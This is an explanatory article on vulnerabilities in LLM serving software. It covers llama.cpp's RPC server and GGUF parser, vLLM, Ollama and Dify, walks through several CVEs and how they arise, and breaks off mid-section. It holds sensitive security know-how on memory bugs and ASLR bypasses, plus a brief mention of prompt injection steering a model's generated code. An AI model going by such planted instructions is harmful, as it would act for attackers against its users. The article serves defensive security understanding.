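# Security vulnerabilities in LLM serving frameworks, from llama.cpp to Dify

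## What LLM serving software does and where untrusted input enters it

A large language model (LLM) is stored as files of numbers called weights. LLM serving software loads the weights into memory, converts a user's text into numbers, runs the model's arithmetic and converts the result back into text. It usually does this over a network, so that a chatbot or code editor on another machine can use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic run such software for their customers. Anyone who runs an openly published model on their own hardware also needs serving software, and the popular packages are open source. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026), a study from the security firm Cyera, lists the usual motives for self-hosting as privacy, cost and rules against sending data to third parties. People who self-host therefore often have sensitive data to protect.

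An inference engine loads a model's weights and computes its output. llama.cpp, written in C and C++, is the common choice for laptops and single machines, and comes with a small web server called llama-server. Ollama is easier to use and, like many desktop and phone apps, is built on llama.cpp. vLLM and SGLang serve many users at once from data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Above the engine there is often an application platform, such as Dify or Langflow, where people build chatbots, multi-step workflows and tool-using agents. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses narrower categories, dividing the software into engines, serving frameworks (including Ollama), user interfaces and developer tools, but the two layers of engine and platform are enough to explain most of the security problems.

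### One request, from browser to GPU

Suppose a company runs a staff chatbot on Dify, with vLLM serving the model, and an employee asks it how much parental leave she can take.

Her browser reaches Dify first. A Dify installation consists of about a dozen programs. Dify's installation guide lists, among others, the nginx web server, the PostgreSQL database, the Redis in-memory store, the Weaviate vector database (which finds passages by similarity of meaning), sandboxes for running code, and a proxy for outgoing requests. Dify checks her session, searches the staff handbook for relevant passages and joins them to her question to make the prompt. An intruder would find more here than anywhere else in the installation, because Dify holds the conversations, the uploaded documents and the API keys for outside model providers. It also holds a master secret. According to Dify's configuration reference,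 this secret signs session cookies, login tokens and file links, and encrypts credentials for third-party services. If several tenants (customers or departments with separate workspaces) share the installation, all of this is stored together, and mostly Dify's own code keeps one tenant out of another's data.

The request next reaches a gateway, if there is one. A gateway is a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on behalf of another server and forwards only the ones it should. It can check the caller's credentials, limit the request rate and block access to the engine's administrative functions. Every prompt passes through it, and it may hold the engine's access key. Small installations often have no gateway, although vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators, calls it the most effective protection for the web interface.

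The engine formats the conversation with the model's chat template, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, appends it and repeats. Each step uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer of the model. These numbers don't change once computed, so the engine can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this reduces the number of key-value pairs computed per layer from 500,500 to 1,000. vLLM can also reuse the cache between requests that open with the same text, such as a long system prompt, and by default it does so even when they come from different users. The engine therefore holds the model's weights, the prompts in progress and keys and values from other users' recent prompts.

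A large model does not fit on one GPU, and sometimes not on one machine, so vLLM splits the work among worker processes, which exchange partial results and sometimes KV cache contents. The vLLM developers describe all of this traffic between machines as insecure by default. For speed, the underlying PyTorch library sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks, on the assumption that the operator has isolated the network. When vLLM starts workers through Ray, a program for running Python across a cluster, it can also copy nearly all of the main process's environment variables to them, which commonly include Hugging Face tokens and cloud storage keys.

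The answer about parental leave goes back the same way.

### What an outsider can supply

The prompt is a string that the engine turns into tokens, and it poses fairly little risk to the engine's own code. The settings sent with it deserve more suspicion. One of them sets how many alternative answers the engine generates for the same prompt, and memory use and GPU time grow in proportion to that number. vLLM caps the number at 16,384 by default, and its developers suggest a cap of 64 or 128 for a public server.

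Images, audio and video are riskier because the engine has to decode them, and a small compressed file can unpack into a huge one. By default, vLLM now won't download more than 256 MB for one media item, or decode more than ten minutes of audio or about 179 million pixels. Clients may also send embeddings, which are media or text already converted into the model's internal numbers. These arrive as tensors (multi-dimensional arrays). A sparse tensor lists only its non-zero entries along with its full size, so a payload of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes if the engine uses that size without checking it. Clients can also send a web address for the server to fetch media from, which lets an outsider choose where the server connects.

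Model files routinely come from strangers. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, starts with metadata giving the number, shape and type of the tensors that follow. The loader uses these values, which the uploader controls, to decide how much memory to reserve and how far to read. Other model repositories include Python code alongside the weights. An engine may also load additional components while it runs, such as LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. vLLM disables this feature by default, and its developers advise against enabling it where untrusted clients can connect.

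On an application platform, the outsider may be a legitimate user, whose workflow definitions can contain addresses to fetch, files to open and code to run. Documents uploaded for the chatbot to search go through parsers, much as images go through decoders. Text in a document can also carry instructions that the model follows (prompt injection). If the model can run code, an attacker who plants such instructions partly controls the code it produces. vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that runs model-generated code in a container, which can reach the local network by default.

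The last two inputs, which are easy to overlook, are the messages between cluster machines and the timing of requests. An outsider who reaches the internal network can forge the messages. Tokarev and Itach count timing among the things an attacker influences, alongside prompts and model files, because when a request arrives can determine whether two parts of a program interfere with each other.

### The basic flaws

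A photo file's header might give the caption's length as 500 characters when the caption has only 20. A program that uses that length without checking it reads 480 characters of whatever lies next in memory, which is an out-of-bounds read. If it then displays the caption, it leaks those characters. Writing 500 characters into a space for 20 is an out-of-bounds write, and it corrupts the neighbouring data.

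A use-after-free is a timing error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. For example, a print server might release the memory of a cancelled job while another thread (a strand of the same program running in parallel) is still printing from it. If the next job is given that memory, the first printer prints pages of a stranger's document. If the program reads the address of its next instruction from that memory, an attacker who controls the new contents can choose which instruction runs next.

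Integer overflow often makes an out-of-bounds write possible. For example, a program might calculate how much memory to reserve for a table by multiplying its rows by its columns and storing the result in a 32-bit variable, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. A table of 65,536 by 65,537 one-byte cells needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, so the variable wraps around to 65,536. The program then reserves only 64 kilobytes, and when it copies in the table, which is about four gigabytes, it writes past the end of that memory.

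These three are memory-safety bugs. The standard obstacle to exploiting them is ASLR (address space layout randomization), in which the operating system puts a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses each time it starts. An attacker who can overwrite memory but does not know where anything is will usually just crash the program. However, ASLR shifts a whole library by a single random amount, so an attacker can work out every address in the library from one leaked address. A read bug that looks minor can therefore matter a great deal when there is also a write bug, because together they may allow remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on the server from across the network.

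The remaining flaws need no knowledge of memory at all.

- Deserialization turns received bytes back into program objects. Python's pickle format can include an instruction to call a function during loading, so a web shop that keeps a customer's basket as a pickle in the customer's own browser will run whatever the customer puts there.
- In server-side request forgery (SSRF) an attacker borrows the server's position on the network. A site offers to fetch a profile picture from any address, and a visitor enters that of an internal service, such as the one from which cloud machines collect their credentials.
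- Path traversal uses sequences such as `../`, meaning "one folder up". If a download page joins a file name from the visitor to the name of its public folder, enough of these sequences lead out of that folder to the server's private files.
- Missing authorization is the plainest. A customer logs in, changes the invoice number in the address bar and sees someone else's invoice. The site established who the customer was (authentication) and never checked what that customer may see (authorization).

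A project's programming language strongly affects which of these flaws it has. C and C++ leave memory management to the programmer. Ordinary arrays have no automatic bounds check, and many arithmetic results wrap silently when they overflow. Tokarev and Itach point out that llama.cpp's core allocates and frees memory by hand, without a garbage collector. They also found that several interfaces lacked adequate locks to stop one thread from freeing memory that another was using. In Python, reading past the end of a list raises an error, integers grow as needed, and the interpreter keeps an object alive for as long as anything refers to it.

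Python offers no such protection for the other group. An application platform mostly fetches addresses, opens files, loads objects and decides whose data a request may touch, and no programming language can determine whether a document belongs to the person requesting it. Pickle makes things worse because it is in the standard library and is the easiest way to send an object to another process. The split is only a tendency, however. vLLM is largely Python, but its tensor arithmetic and much of its media decoding run in compiled libraries, where memory-safety bugs are possible. A programmer can also omit an authorization check from a C++ server just as easily.

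### What a CVE number and a score tell an operator

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly known vulnerability, so that advisories, scanners and patch notes can refer to it consistently. Software makers, security firms and other approved bodies assign the numbers. They can do so without the agreement of the affected software's maker, so a CVE number does not imply that a fix exists. For example, Tokarev and Itach could not complete the disclosure process with llama.cpp's maintainers, and the security company VulnCheck assigned numbers to their findings instead.

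CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. The base score comes from a fixed formula over a few judgements: whether the attack works over a network, how difficult it is, what privileges and user actions it needs, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, shows the arithmetic well. The flaw is in vLLM; the attack is easy, works over a network, requires no login and no user action, and has a high impact on availability alone. Under CVSS 3.1 that gives

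exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The sum is 7.48, and the rules round it up to 7.5, "high".

The CVSS base score does not reflect how many installations are affected. This vulnerability exists only where vLLM runs across several machines, and the affected connection carries data only when those machines split a single model's tensors between them. A related entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, concerns an older vLLM engine that has been off by default since version 0.8.0. The developers decided not to fix it because the fix would have been invasive and they expected few people to use that set-up. They recommended a secure network instead. "Over a network" in CVSS describes how the attack travels, not whether the port is open to anyone on a particular server. CVSS has optional environmental metrics for adjusting a score to one's own installation,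 but public advisories rarely go beyond the base score.

Scores can also look too low. A flaw that only lets any logged-in user read every other tenant's documents can score 6.5, or "medium", because the attacker needs an account and changes nothing. For a company that hosts rival customers on one platform, it might be the most serious flaw of the year. Scores also depend on the version of the scale. Tokarev and Itach report two llama-server flaws at 8.1 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.2 under CVSS 4.0.

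CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog when it has reliable evidence that someone has used the vulnerability in a real attack, and sets US civilian agencies a deadline for dealing with it. An entry is therefore strong evidence of danger, but nobody may be looking for attacks, especially on software that people run on their own machines, so a missing entry is only weak evidence of safety.

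### Where each program listens, and whom it admits

Default settings matter because scores leave out reachability. A server that listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. One that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every network interface, so only a firewall or router can keep other machines from reaching it.

| Program | Default address and port | Default authentication |
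|---|---|---|
| llama-server | 127.0.0.1, port 8080 | None; API key optional |
| Ollama | 127.0.0.1, port 11434 | None |
| vLLM | All interfaces, port 8000 | None; API key optional, covers part of the server |
| Dify | Port 80, at the server's own address | User accounts; no password on the initial set-up page |

The llama-server values come from the *llama-server* manual page, which the Linux distribution Debian published in August 2026 from the program's own option text. The page lists the riskier features as off by default, including unloading an idle model and tools that let a model read files or run commands. Ollama's address is in its *FAQ*, and the security company Elastic confirms the address and the lack of authentication in *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a rule for detecting exposed servers. The vLLM option reference gives no default host or key, and the start-up code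 makes the server listen on all interfaces if no host is set. Dify's *Quick Start* directs the operator to a set-up page to create the administrator account. Anyone else who can reach that page could create the account first, unless the operator has set the optional initial password.

Published research does not always agree with these documents. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default, and Tokarev and Itach describe llama-server as "typically bound to 0.0.0.0:8080". The projects' documentation is the better authority on the default, but the researchers may well be right about what they see in practice. Containers are a likely reason for the difference. A server inside a container normally has to listen on 0.0.0.0 to be reachable from outside, so people who package these programs change the setting, and their users inherit the change.

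An engine that listens only on loopback can still receive untrusted input through a reverse proxy or a web browser on the same machine. Ollama's FAQ includes a sample nginx configuration that forwards outside requests to the local port without requiring a password. An operator who copies it onto a public server exposes the engine to the internet, even though Ollama itself still listens only on 127.0.0.1. By default, llama-server lets pages from any website call it and read the replies, so a page the user visits could reach a local model unless the browser blocks the attempt. Ollama's default list of permitted origins is much shorter.

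Setting an API key in vLLM protects only paths under four prefixes, including `/v1`, and the vLLM developers warn operators not to rely on it alone. On servers that generate text, an anonymous caller can still use other paths on the same port to get text from the model, pause the engine, or reach the function that replaces the model's weights.

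## llama.cpp's RPC server: bounds checks that special cases skip

A model with 70 billion weights, at four bits per weight, takes up 35 GB. Someone with two desktop computers, each with a 24 GB graphics card, needs both cards to hold it. llama.cpp has an optional component for this, the RPC server. (RPC stands for remote procedure call, in which one program runs functions inside another over a network.) The program rpc-server runs on each helper machine and makes its GPU available. The main llama.cpp program, the client, sends part of the arithmetic to the helpers and collects the results.

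Rohlf (2025), in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, describes the protocol between them. GGML is the tensor library that does llama.cpp's arithmetic, and its developers wrote the protocol themselves instead of using a standard one. Each message consists of a command number, a length and a body. There is no login. A session runs roughly like this:

1. The client asks for a buffer, a block of the server's memory of a certain size. The server reserves the block and replies with an identifier for it. A second command returns the address where the buffer's contents begin.
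2. The client uploads its share of the model's weights. With each tensor comes a description, which gives the type of number, the dimensions, the buffer that the tensor belongs to and the address of its data.
3. The client sends a graph, which is a list of tensor descriptions with the operation that produces each one, such as a matrix multiplication. The server rebuilds the tensors from their descriptions and carries out the operations.
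4. The client reads back the result.

There are also commands for copying one tensor into another on the server and for running the previous graph again.

The data address in each description is the risky part. When llama.cpp runs on one machine, it computes these addresses itself and can rely on them, but the RPC server receives them from another machine. If a buffer begins at address 10,000 and is 4,000 bytes long, a 1,000-byte tensor at address 12,000 lies inside it. At 13,500 the tensor would run 500 bytes past the end, and at 9,000 it would lie entirely before the start. The server therefore has to compare both ends of every tensor in every command with both ends of a buffer it actually reserved. If one command lacks this check, a client can name any address in the program's memory and make the server read or write there. This is worse than the usual out-of-bounds access, which reaches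 only neighbouring data.

### The flaws of 2024 and the repairs of 2025

The developers merged the first version of the RPC server on 14 May 2024. Three months later it had three CVEs, all fixed in build b3561 (llama.cpp numbers its builds consecutively). OSV's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024) concerns the type field. GGML keeps facts about each number type in a table. The server looked up the client's type number without checking that it was in the table, so it could read past the table's end. The other two CVEs concern the data address. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-42478* (2024) let a client read from any address, and Mondoo's *CVE-2024-42479* let a client write to any address.

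The write flaw scored 10, the maximum, and the read flaw only 5.3. The lower score is based on rating the harm to confidentiality as "low", which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that lets a stranger read all of the program's memory.

Where the developers put the 2024 fixes mattered later. According to GitHub's *GHSA-j8rj-fmpv-wcxw*, the 2026 advisory for CVE-2026-34159, they added bounds checks to the commands that read and write tensors, which the address flaws had used, but not to the shared function that rebuilds a tensor from its description. The command that runs a graph also uses that function, through a separate route that the 2024 patches did not touch.

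In 2025 the security researcher Ruikai Peng published a demonstration against the same server. According to Rohlf's summary, Peng exploited a heap overflow that a remote client could trigger. A heap overflow is an out-of-bounds write in the heap, the pool from which a program reserves memory while it runs. This one allowed remote code execution. Benatto (2025), in *Possible RCE in llama-cpp on Fedora 42*, relayed the warning to Fedora Linux's packagers on 7 April with the severity set to urgent. They closed the ticket on 20 April with a corrected package.

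Two kinds of repair followed, the first of which was ordinary input checking. *fix(rpc): Improve input validation and error handling* made llama.cpp's server verify the type number before building a tensor and guard against integer overflow when calculating a graph's message size. It also made several commands reject out-of-range requests with an error instead of stopping the whole server.

Rohlf fuzzed the RPC server as a side project, feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzers already existed for other parts of llama.cpp but not for the RPC code. Rohlf's crashed the server immediately. Commands in an unexpected order made the server dereference a null pointer, and a false message length made it try to allocate that much memory. Neither flaw is much use to an attacker beyond causing a crash, and Rohlf submitted fixes for the null pointer crashes. But such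 early crashes stop a fuzzer from reaching deeper code, where Rohlf thought the more serious flaws probably were. Rohlf also judged the message handling "mostly sane" and the design the real weakness, since it has neither authentication nor a sandbox.

### CVE-2026-34159: a tensor with no buffer

The next serious flaw was in the function that the 2024 patches had not changed. An attacker controls the tensor descriptions in a graph, each of which specifies a buffer and a data address. When the server rebuilt a tensor for a graph, it checked the address against the buffer's limits only if there was a buffer. If the buffer field was 0, meaning "none", the server skipped the check and used the client's address anyway.

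A made-up buffer identifier had the same result. The code looked up each identifier in the server's list of buffers and, apparently as a precaution, replaced any it did not find with 0. This happened just before the bounds check and made the code skip it.

An attacker needs no account, only a connection to the server's port, which is 50052 by default. The operator must have compiled llama.cpp with the RPC option and started rpc-server. The flaw is severe because a graph can contain many tensors and operations, including copies, so one request can both read and write anywhere in the process's memory. The 2024 flaws allowed only one or the other. The person who reported the new flaw had a working exploit by 7 February 2026 and used it to run a command on a test server as root, the administrator account with full privileges. The server ran as root because it was in a container, where root is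 a common default.

The flaw had been there since the first version, and neither the 2024 patches nor the 2025 hardening removed it. The developers fixed it in March 2026 in build b8492, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists as the first safe version in *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*. The short fix made the server refuse any tensor with a missing buffer when building a graph.

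That turned out to be too strict. In a discussion on GitHub (2026) dated 26 March, users described multi-machine set-ups that had stopped working because the server rejected their graphs with a "null buffer" error. A follow-up patch fixed the problem for the user who had first reported it. Another user, with NVIDIA cards of two different generations, still could not run a model and now got an error about an invalid data address. Evidently legitimate clients also send tensors without a buffer, so the exception in the original code had a purpose and deleting it was not enough. The server also needed a rule for handling the address when there is no buffer.

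### Why the protocol's own replies defeat ASLR

ASLR is supposed to keep an attacker from knowing which memory address to name, but the RPC server gives addresses to every client in normal use. The identifier that a client receives for a new buffer is the memory address of the server's record of that buffer, and the second command in step 1 returns the address of the buffer's contents. An attacker can therefore get both addresses without exploiting a bug.

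It is as if a cloakroom attendant told each customer which hook their coat is on instead of giving them a numbered ticket. The customer could then work out where the other coats hang.

These addresses lie in the heap, so they don't directly show where the program's code is. But the heap also contains addresses of the program's own functions. A client that can read memory from a known starting point can find one of these and use it to locate the rest of that function's library. With CVE-2026-34159, the attacker has both the starting point and the ability to read, so the advisory describes the bypass as complete.

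Rohlf had noticed the leak in July 2025 and proposed identifying each buffer by a random number, which the server would look up in a table with almost no overhead. (Rohlf also tried OpenAI's o4-mini model on the relevant lines, and it did not recognise them as a leak.) The proposal covered only the identifiers, and Rohlf warned that the tensor descriptions leaked addresses in other places. In February 2026, the reporter of CVE-2026-34159 found that the server still used raw addresses as identifiers, with no table. In the published description of the flaw from November 2026, attackers still learn buffer addresses through the same command.

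Part of the leak is hard to remove because the client needs the address of the buffer's contents to calculate each tensor's data address. Hiding it would mean changing the protocol so that a client requests, say, byte 2,000 of buffer 7 and the server calculates the address. The server would still have to check that the buffer contains that byte.

### CVE-2026-137567: a tensor with no elements

Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, credits Min P. Hong of SEWORKS with finding the November flaw. When handling the command that copies one tensor into another, the server skipped the bounds check on the destination tensor if it had zero elements.

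The server still copied data to the destination's address after skipping the check. Skipping it seems reasonable at first, because a tensor with no elements takes up no memory and so can't extend outside its buffer. But the size of the copy must not have come from the destination, since copying zero bytes would have done no damage. It presumably came from the source tensor. According to the NVD description in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), the destination has to be at an address below the start of the buffer, which suggests that a separate check on the upper end still worked.

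As with CVE-2026-34159, an attacker needs a running RPC server and a reachable port, but no account. The effect is somewhat narrower because the attacker can write but not read. The advisory lists the result as a crash or code execution. Someone had shown code execution on a real server with the earlier flaw, but in late November 2026 this one had no public exploit and no reported attack. Code execution is therefore an expert assessment, though a believable one given the leaked addresses. ThreatRoundup lists a score of 9.3 on the CVSS 4.0 scale, and Faisal lists 9.8, which is what the same judgements produce under CVSS 3.1.

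The developers released the fix, build b12658, on 24 November, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. Builds b11450 to b12657 are vulnerable. The flaw first appeared some 3,000 builds after the fix for CVE-2026-34159, so a later code change must have introduced it, rather than it being another leftover from 2024. Quite possibly somebody needed empty tensors to work, much as users in March had needed tensors without buffers.

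Side by side, the two flaws look like this:

```
CVE-2026-34159
    if the tensor has a buffer:
        check that its data lies inside the buffer
    use the data address

CVE-2026-137567
    if the destination has any elements:
        check that its data lies inside the buffer
    copy to the data address
```

In both, the last line is outside the condition. The programmer correctly saw that in a special case there was nothing to check, but the code then carried on as though the check had succeeded. A safer version deals with the special case by getting rid of the address:

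```
    if the tensor has no buffer or no elements:
        treat it as having no data, and copy nothing
    otherwise, if its data does not lie inside a known buffer:
        refuse the request
```

This accepts the honest client's empty tensor, and a dishonest client gains nothing by sending one, because the server throws the address away.

A third bug involving zero was less serious. GGML stores some types of number in blocks, and a few types that it no longer uses have a block size of 0. According to llama.cpp's release note for build b8464, a client could crash the server by naming one of these types, which made the server divide by zero. The fix was to reject such types before the division.

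CVE-2026-39909, which Olivier Laflamme found and the developers fixed in b8585, is a use-after-free that checking every address at the right moment would not have prevented. The server keeps the most recent graph so that a client can run it again without resending it. VulnCheck's *llama cpp use after free in rpc graph recompute handler* explains that a client could release the buffers the graph referred to and then ask for another run. The stored addresses, valid when the server saved them, would then point to memory that might hold something else. This flaw too could allow code execution without a login. VulnCheck scored it 9.2, slightly below the November flaw, because the attack is harder to carry out.

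### Whether these count as vulnerabilities

llama.cpp's maintainers have never presented the RPC server as safe. Its README calls it a proof of concept, "fragile and insecure", and tells operators never to run it on an open network or in a sensitive environment. It is not compiled by default, and it listens only on the local machine unless someone changes the setting. On 22 April 2025, shortly after Peng's demonstration, llama.cpp's creator, Georgi Gerganov, added another warning to the project's security policy, telling users not to use the RPC backend where they must expose a model to an untrusted network (Gerganov, 2025, *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*). On this view, someone who connects rpc-server to such a network has ignored the instructions, and the consequences are not a defect in the program. Rohlf, after finding several of the defects, agreed that nobody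 should expose the server publicly until it has had substantial work.

The reporter of CVE-2026-34159 argued in the advisory that the component exists to connect several machines, so using it as intended means changing the local-only default. The reporter added that operators run it in production, that the code ships in the official build system, and that containers often publish the port to the outside. Third-party documentation also encourages wide exposure. In Docs.rs' *llama-cpp-4 0.3.0*, a library for using llama.cpp from Rust, the example address for an RPC server is 0.0.0.0 (every interface).

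The reply is convincing about internal networks but weaker about the internet. A company's "trusted network" includes every laptop and printer on it, and an intruder who has taken over one of them can reach port 50052 on the GPU machine as easily as an employee can. Claims about how many RPC servers face the public internet are mostly impressions. Halo Security's *llama.cpp RPC Server Use-After-Free Vulnerability* rates public exposure at 3 out of 5 because such services usually sit on internal or restricted networks, which is a general judgement about the type of software rather than a count. There is also no evidence of attacks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) gives that flaw a score of 9.8 but a predicted chance of exploitation below 1%, and does not show it in the KEV catalog.

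Both sides can agree that the server belongs on an isolated network, but in practice they differ over whether the project should announce flaws in it as security issues. In July 2025 Rohlf wrote that the project no longer issued advisories for the RPC server and would not do so until there was more confidence in its security.

The written rule has changed since then, but it still doesn't clearly cover RPC. At the end of 2025, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* invited private reports of vulnerabilities, except on topics in its chapter on secure use, which contains the warning about RPC. On 11 January 2026 the maintainers merged llama.cpp pull request 18752, whose title includes the phrase "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". The new policy lists the directories in which a flaw counts, including everything under `ggml/`, where the RPC code is. But it keeps the exception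 for topics in the chapter on secure use, so an RPC flaw is in scope by location but excluded by subject. The warning alone can't settle which applies, because the same sentence also warns against llama-server, which the new list explicitly covers, apart from some of its features.

The new policy also requires reporters to supply a working demonstration, which the old one did not. The old policy let people use AI to find flaws and write reports if they disclosed it and reviewed the result by hand. The new one bans reports written entirely by AI.

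The maintainers' responses in 2026 have been mixed. When someone submitted the division by zero as a security advisory, a maintainer suggested sending an ordinary patch instead. The reporter of CVE-2026-34159 first went to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, on 8 February. After CERT/CC closed the case, the reporter wrote to the maintainers directly, acknowledging that their policy excluded RPC. The maintainers fixed the flaw, and it got an advisory on the project's GitHub page. This departs from what Rohlf described, but it looks like an exception for an unusually severe case, because the advisories for the use-after-free and the November flaw came from VulnCheck.

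Despite the policy, the developers have repaired the worst flaws, but lesser ones have received less attention. NVD's *CVE-2026-78147 Detail* reports that, even after the March fix, the server did not validate the fields that specify an operation and its parameters. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* describes a crash that a client can cause with bad tensor dimensions. Someone opened a public GitHub issue for each of these flaws, but both issues were closed automatically for inactivity. For a third flaw, a crash caused by an empty address, Debian's *CVE-2026-78148* records a fix that was still waiting for a maintainer to accept it, and lists the llama.cpp packages in both of Debian's development branches as vulnerable.

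## Malicious model files: llama.cpp's GGUF parser and Ollama's memory leak

Few people run llama.cpp's RPC server, but everyone who uses llama.cpp loads model files. A GGUF file describes its tensors much as an RPC client does, and whoever makes the file chooses every number in it. GGUF is safer than Python's pickle in one respect, because it has no instruction that makes the loader call a function. (It can carry a chat template, which is a small program, but that risk belongs with the risks of other code in model repositories.) The danger in parsing GGUF comes from the arithmetic the loader does with the file's numbers.

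### What a GGUF file contains

According to the format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a file has four parts:

1. The header gives the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. The metadata is a list of named values, such as the model's architecture, author and licence. A text value starts with its length, and an array starts with the type and number of its elements.
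3. Each tensor has a description, with its name, its number of dimensions, the size of each dimension, the type of number it holds, and an offset, which is the distance from the start of part 4 to the tensor's data.
4. The weights themselves come last and usually take up several gigabytes.

A loader works through the file from the front and has to reserve memory for most items before it reads them. These fields control how much it reserves and reads:

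| Field in the file | What the loader decides from it |
|---|---|
| Number of metadata entries | Memory for the list of entries |
| Length of a text | Memory for the text |
| Type and number of array elements | Memory for the array |
| Number of tensors | Memory for the list of descriptions |
| Number of dimensions | How many sizes to read for one tensor |
| Sizes of the dimensions, type of number | Memory for the tensor's weights |
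| Offset | Where in the file to start reading the weights |

GGUF files have no field for a tensor's size in bytes, so the loader calculates it from the tensor's shape and type. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of two-byte numbers takes 33,554,432 bytes. The format's designers made most fields 64 bits wide to allow for larger models, so whoever creates a file can set those fields to values of up to about 18 billion billion.

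### How a size wraps round

Suppose a loader kept sizes in a 16-bit counter, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. A file describes a tensor of 300 by 220 one-byte numbers, which needs 66,000 bytes. The counter wraps round to 66,000 − 65,536 = 464. The loader reserves 464 bytes and then copies 66,000 bytes from the file into them. The last 65,536 bytes, which the file's author chose, overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

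A size limit doesn't help if the loader applies it after the multiplication, because 464 bytes is an ordinary size for a small tensor and would pass any limit that a real model could pass. The loader has to detect the overflow before or during the calculation.

Real loaders use 64-bit sizes, which wrap around only when the dimensions are absurdly large. But the file's author can easily declare such dimensions, since the file doesn't have to contain the data it describes.

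### The flaws of January 2024

On 23 January 2024 the data company Databricks reported flaws in the parser, the part of the loader that interprets the file. Archibald describes six of them in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* and says the parser did almost no bounds checking. The developers merged the fixes on 29 January. The same day, Talos, Cisco's security research group, contacted them about several of the same flaws, which it had found independently.

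The simplest flaw was in how the loader read text. It read the text's length from the file, added one, and reserved that many bytes. Talos's *llama.cpp GGUF library gguf_fread_str heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) explains that the addition could overflow. If the length was the largest 64-bit number, adding one gave 0, and the loader reserved the smallest block the system allocates. It then read the text into that block using the original length. In Talos's test, the program wrote 23 bytes into a one-byte buffer.

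Four of the other flaws were multiplications that could overflow. The loader multiplied the number of metadata entries by the size of one entry, and did the same for tensors, array elements and arrays of text. Talos also reported the tensor flaw, and its *CVE-2024-21825* covers arrays of text. Archibald's sixth flaw resembles the type-number flaw in the RPC server. The loader looked up an array's element type in a table of sizes without checking that the type was in the table, so it could read a meaningless size from beyond the table's end and multiply by that.

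In a separate flaw, CVE-2024-21802, the loader read each tensor's number of dimensions from the file and stored that many sizes, even though it had room for only four. According to Talos, the number could be any 32-bit value, which allows for more than four billion.

A count in the billions doesn't necessarily crash the program at once, because the copying stops when the file runs out. Archibald notes this for arrays, where the file's author can control quite precisely how much memory the overflow reaches.

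Talos scores the flaws in text lengths, text arrays, tensor counts and dimension counts at 8.8 each and warns of code execution. Archibald calls the overflows "fairly easy to exploit". But attacking through a file is harder than attacking through a connection to the RPC server, because the attacker has to finish the file in advance and the loader sends no addresses back, so ASLR is a real obstacle. Archibald argues that earlier entries in the file let the attacker arrange the heap before the overflow, which would help. Code execution seems plausible, but the published demonstrations only cause a crash.

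The two teams' overlapping reports also led to duplicate CVE numbers. The text-length flaw is listed as both CVE-2024-23496 and CVE-2024-25665, so counting CVEs overstates the number of flaws in the parser.

The fixes took six days, but most users had no reason to rush to upgrade for another month. Talos published its findings on 26 February. Willison (2024) linked to Archibald's article in *26th March 2024* and told anyone with an installation more than a month old to upgrade.

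### The overflow comes back

By 2025 the developers had rewritten the parser in C++. The newer ggml source code, which Firefox has a copy of, stores metadata entries and tensor descriptions in C++ vectors. A vector allocates its own memory and rejects impossible sizes, so the parser no longer has to multiply a count by the size of a record. This removed much of the 2024 problem, but the code still calculated the sizes of strings and weights itself.

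The next flaw was in the code that handles the model's vocabulary, the list of tokens stored in the metadata. A June advisory from llama.cpp (2025) describes a length check that converted a token's length to a signed 32-bit number before comparing it with the space available. Such a number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a length of 3,000,000,000 became −1,294,967,296. That is smaller than any buffer, so the check passed, and the program then copied the token using its original length. The developers fixed this in build b5662.

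CVE-2025-53630 followed a month later. This integer overflow in the parser's main function could make the parser read and write outside its heap buffer. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) lists builds up to b5853 as affected. The developers patched it, but another flaw appeared in the same file eight months later. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026) describes the new flaw as a bypass of the earlier one and says "the fix overlooked some areas".

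The newer flaw works like the 300-by-220 example, but with larger numbers. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, a bug report on a related problem, explains that when the parser calculates how much memory the tensor data needs, the result wraps to a small number, and the system allocates a block that is too small. The parser then writes data from the file past the end of the block, by at least 528 bytes according to NVD. Build b8146 fixed the flaw.

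NVD published that entry on 12 March 2026. Six days later llama.cpp published an advisory for CVE-2026-33298, which was in a more basic function.

### How ggml_nbytes measures a tensor

The function `ggml_nbytes` returns the number of bytes that a tensor occupies. It doesn't simply multiply the dimensions together, because GGML tensors can have gaps between their rows. Each dimension has a stride, which is the distance in bytes from one element to the next along that dimension. For ordinary number types, the function finds where the last element begins and adds the size of one element:

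size = bytes per element + sum over all dimensions of (length − 1) × stride

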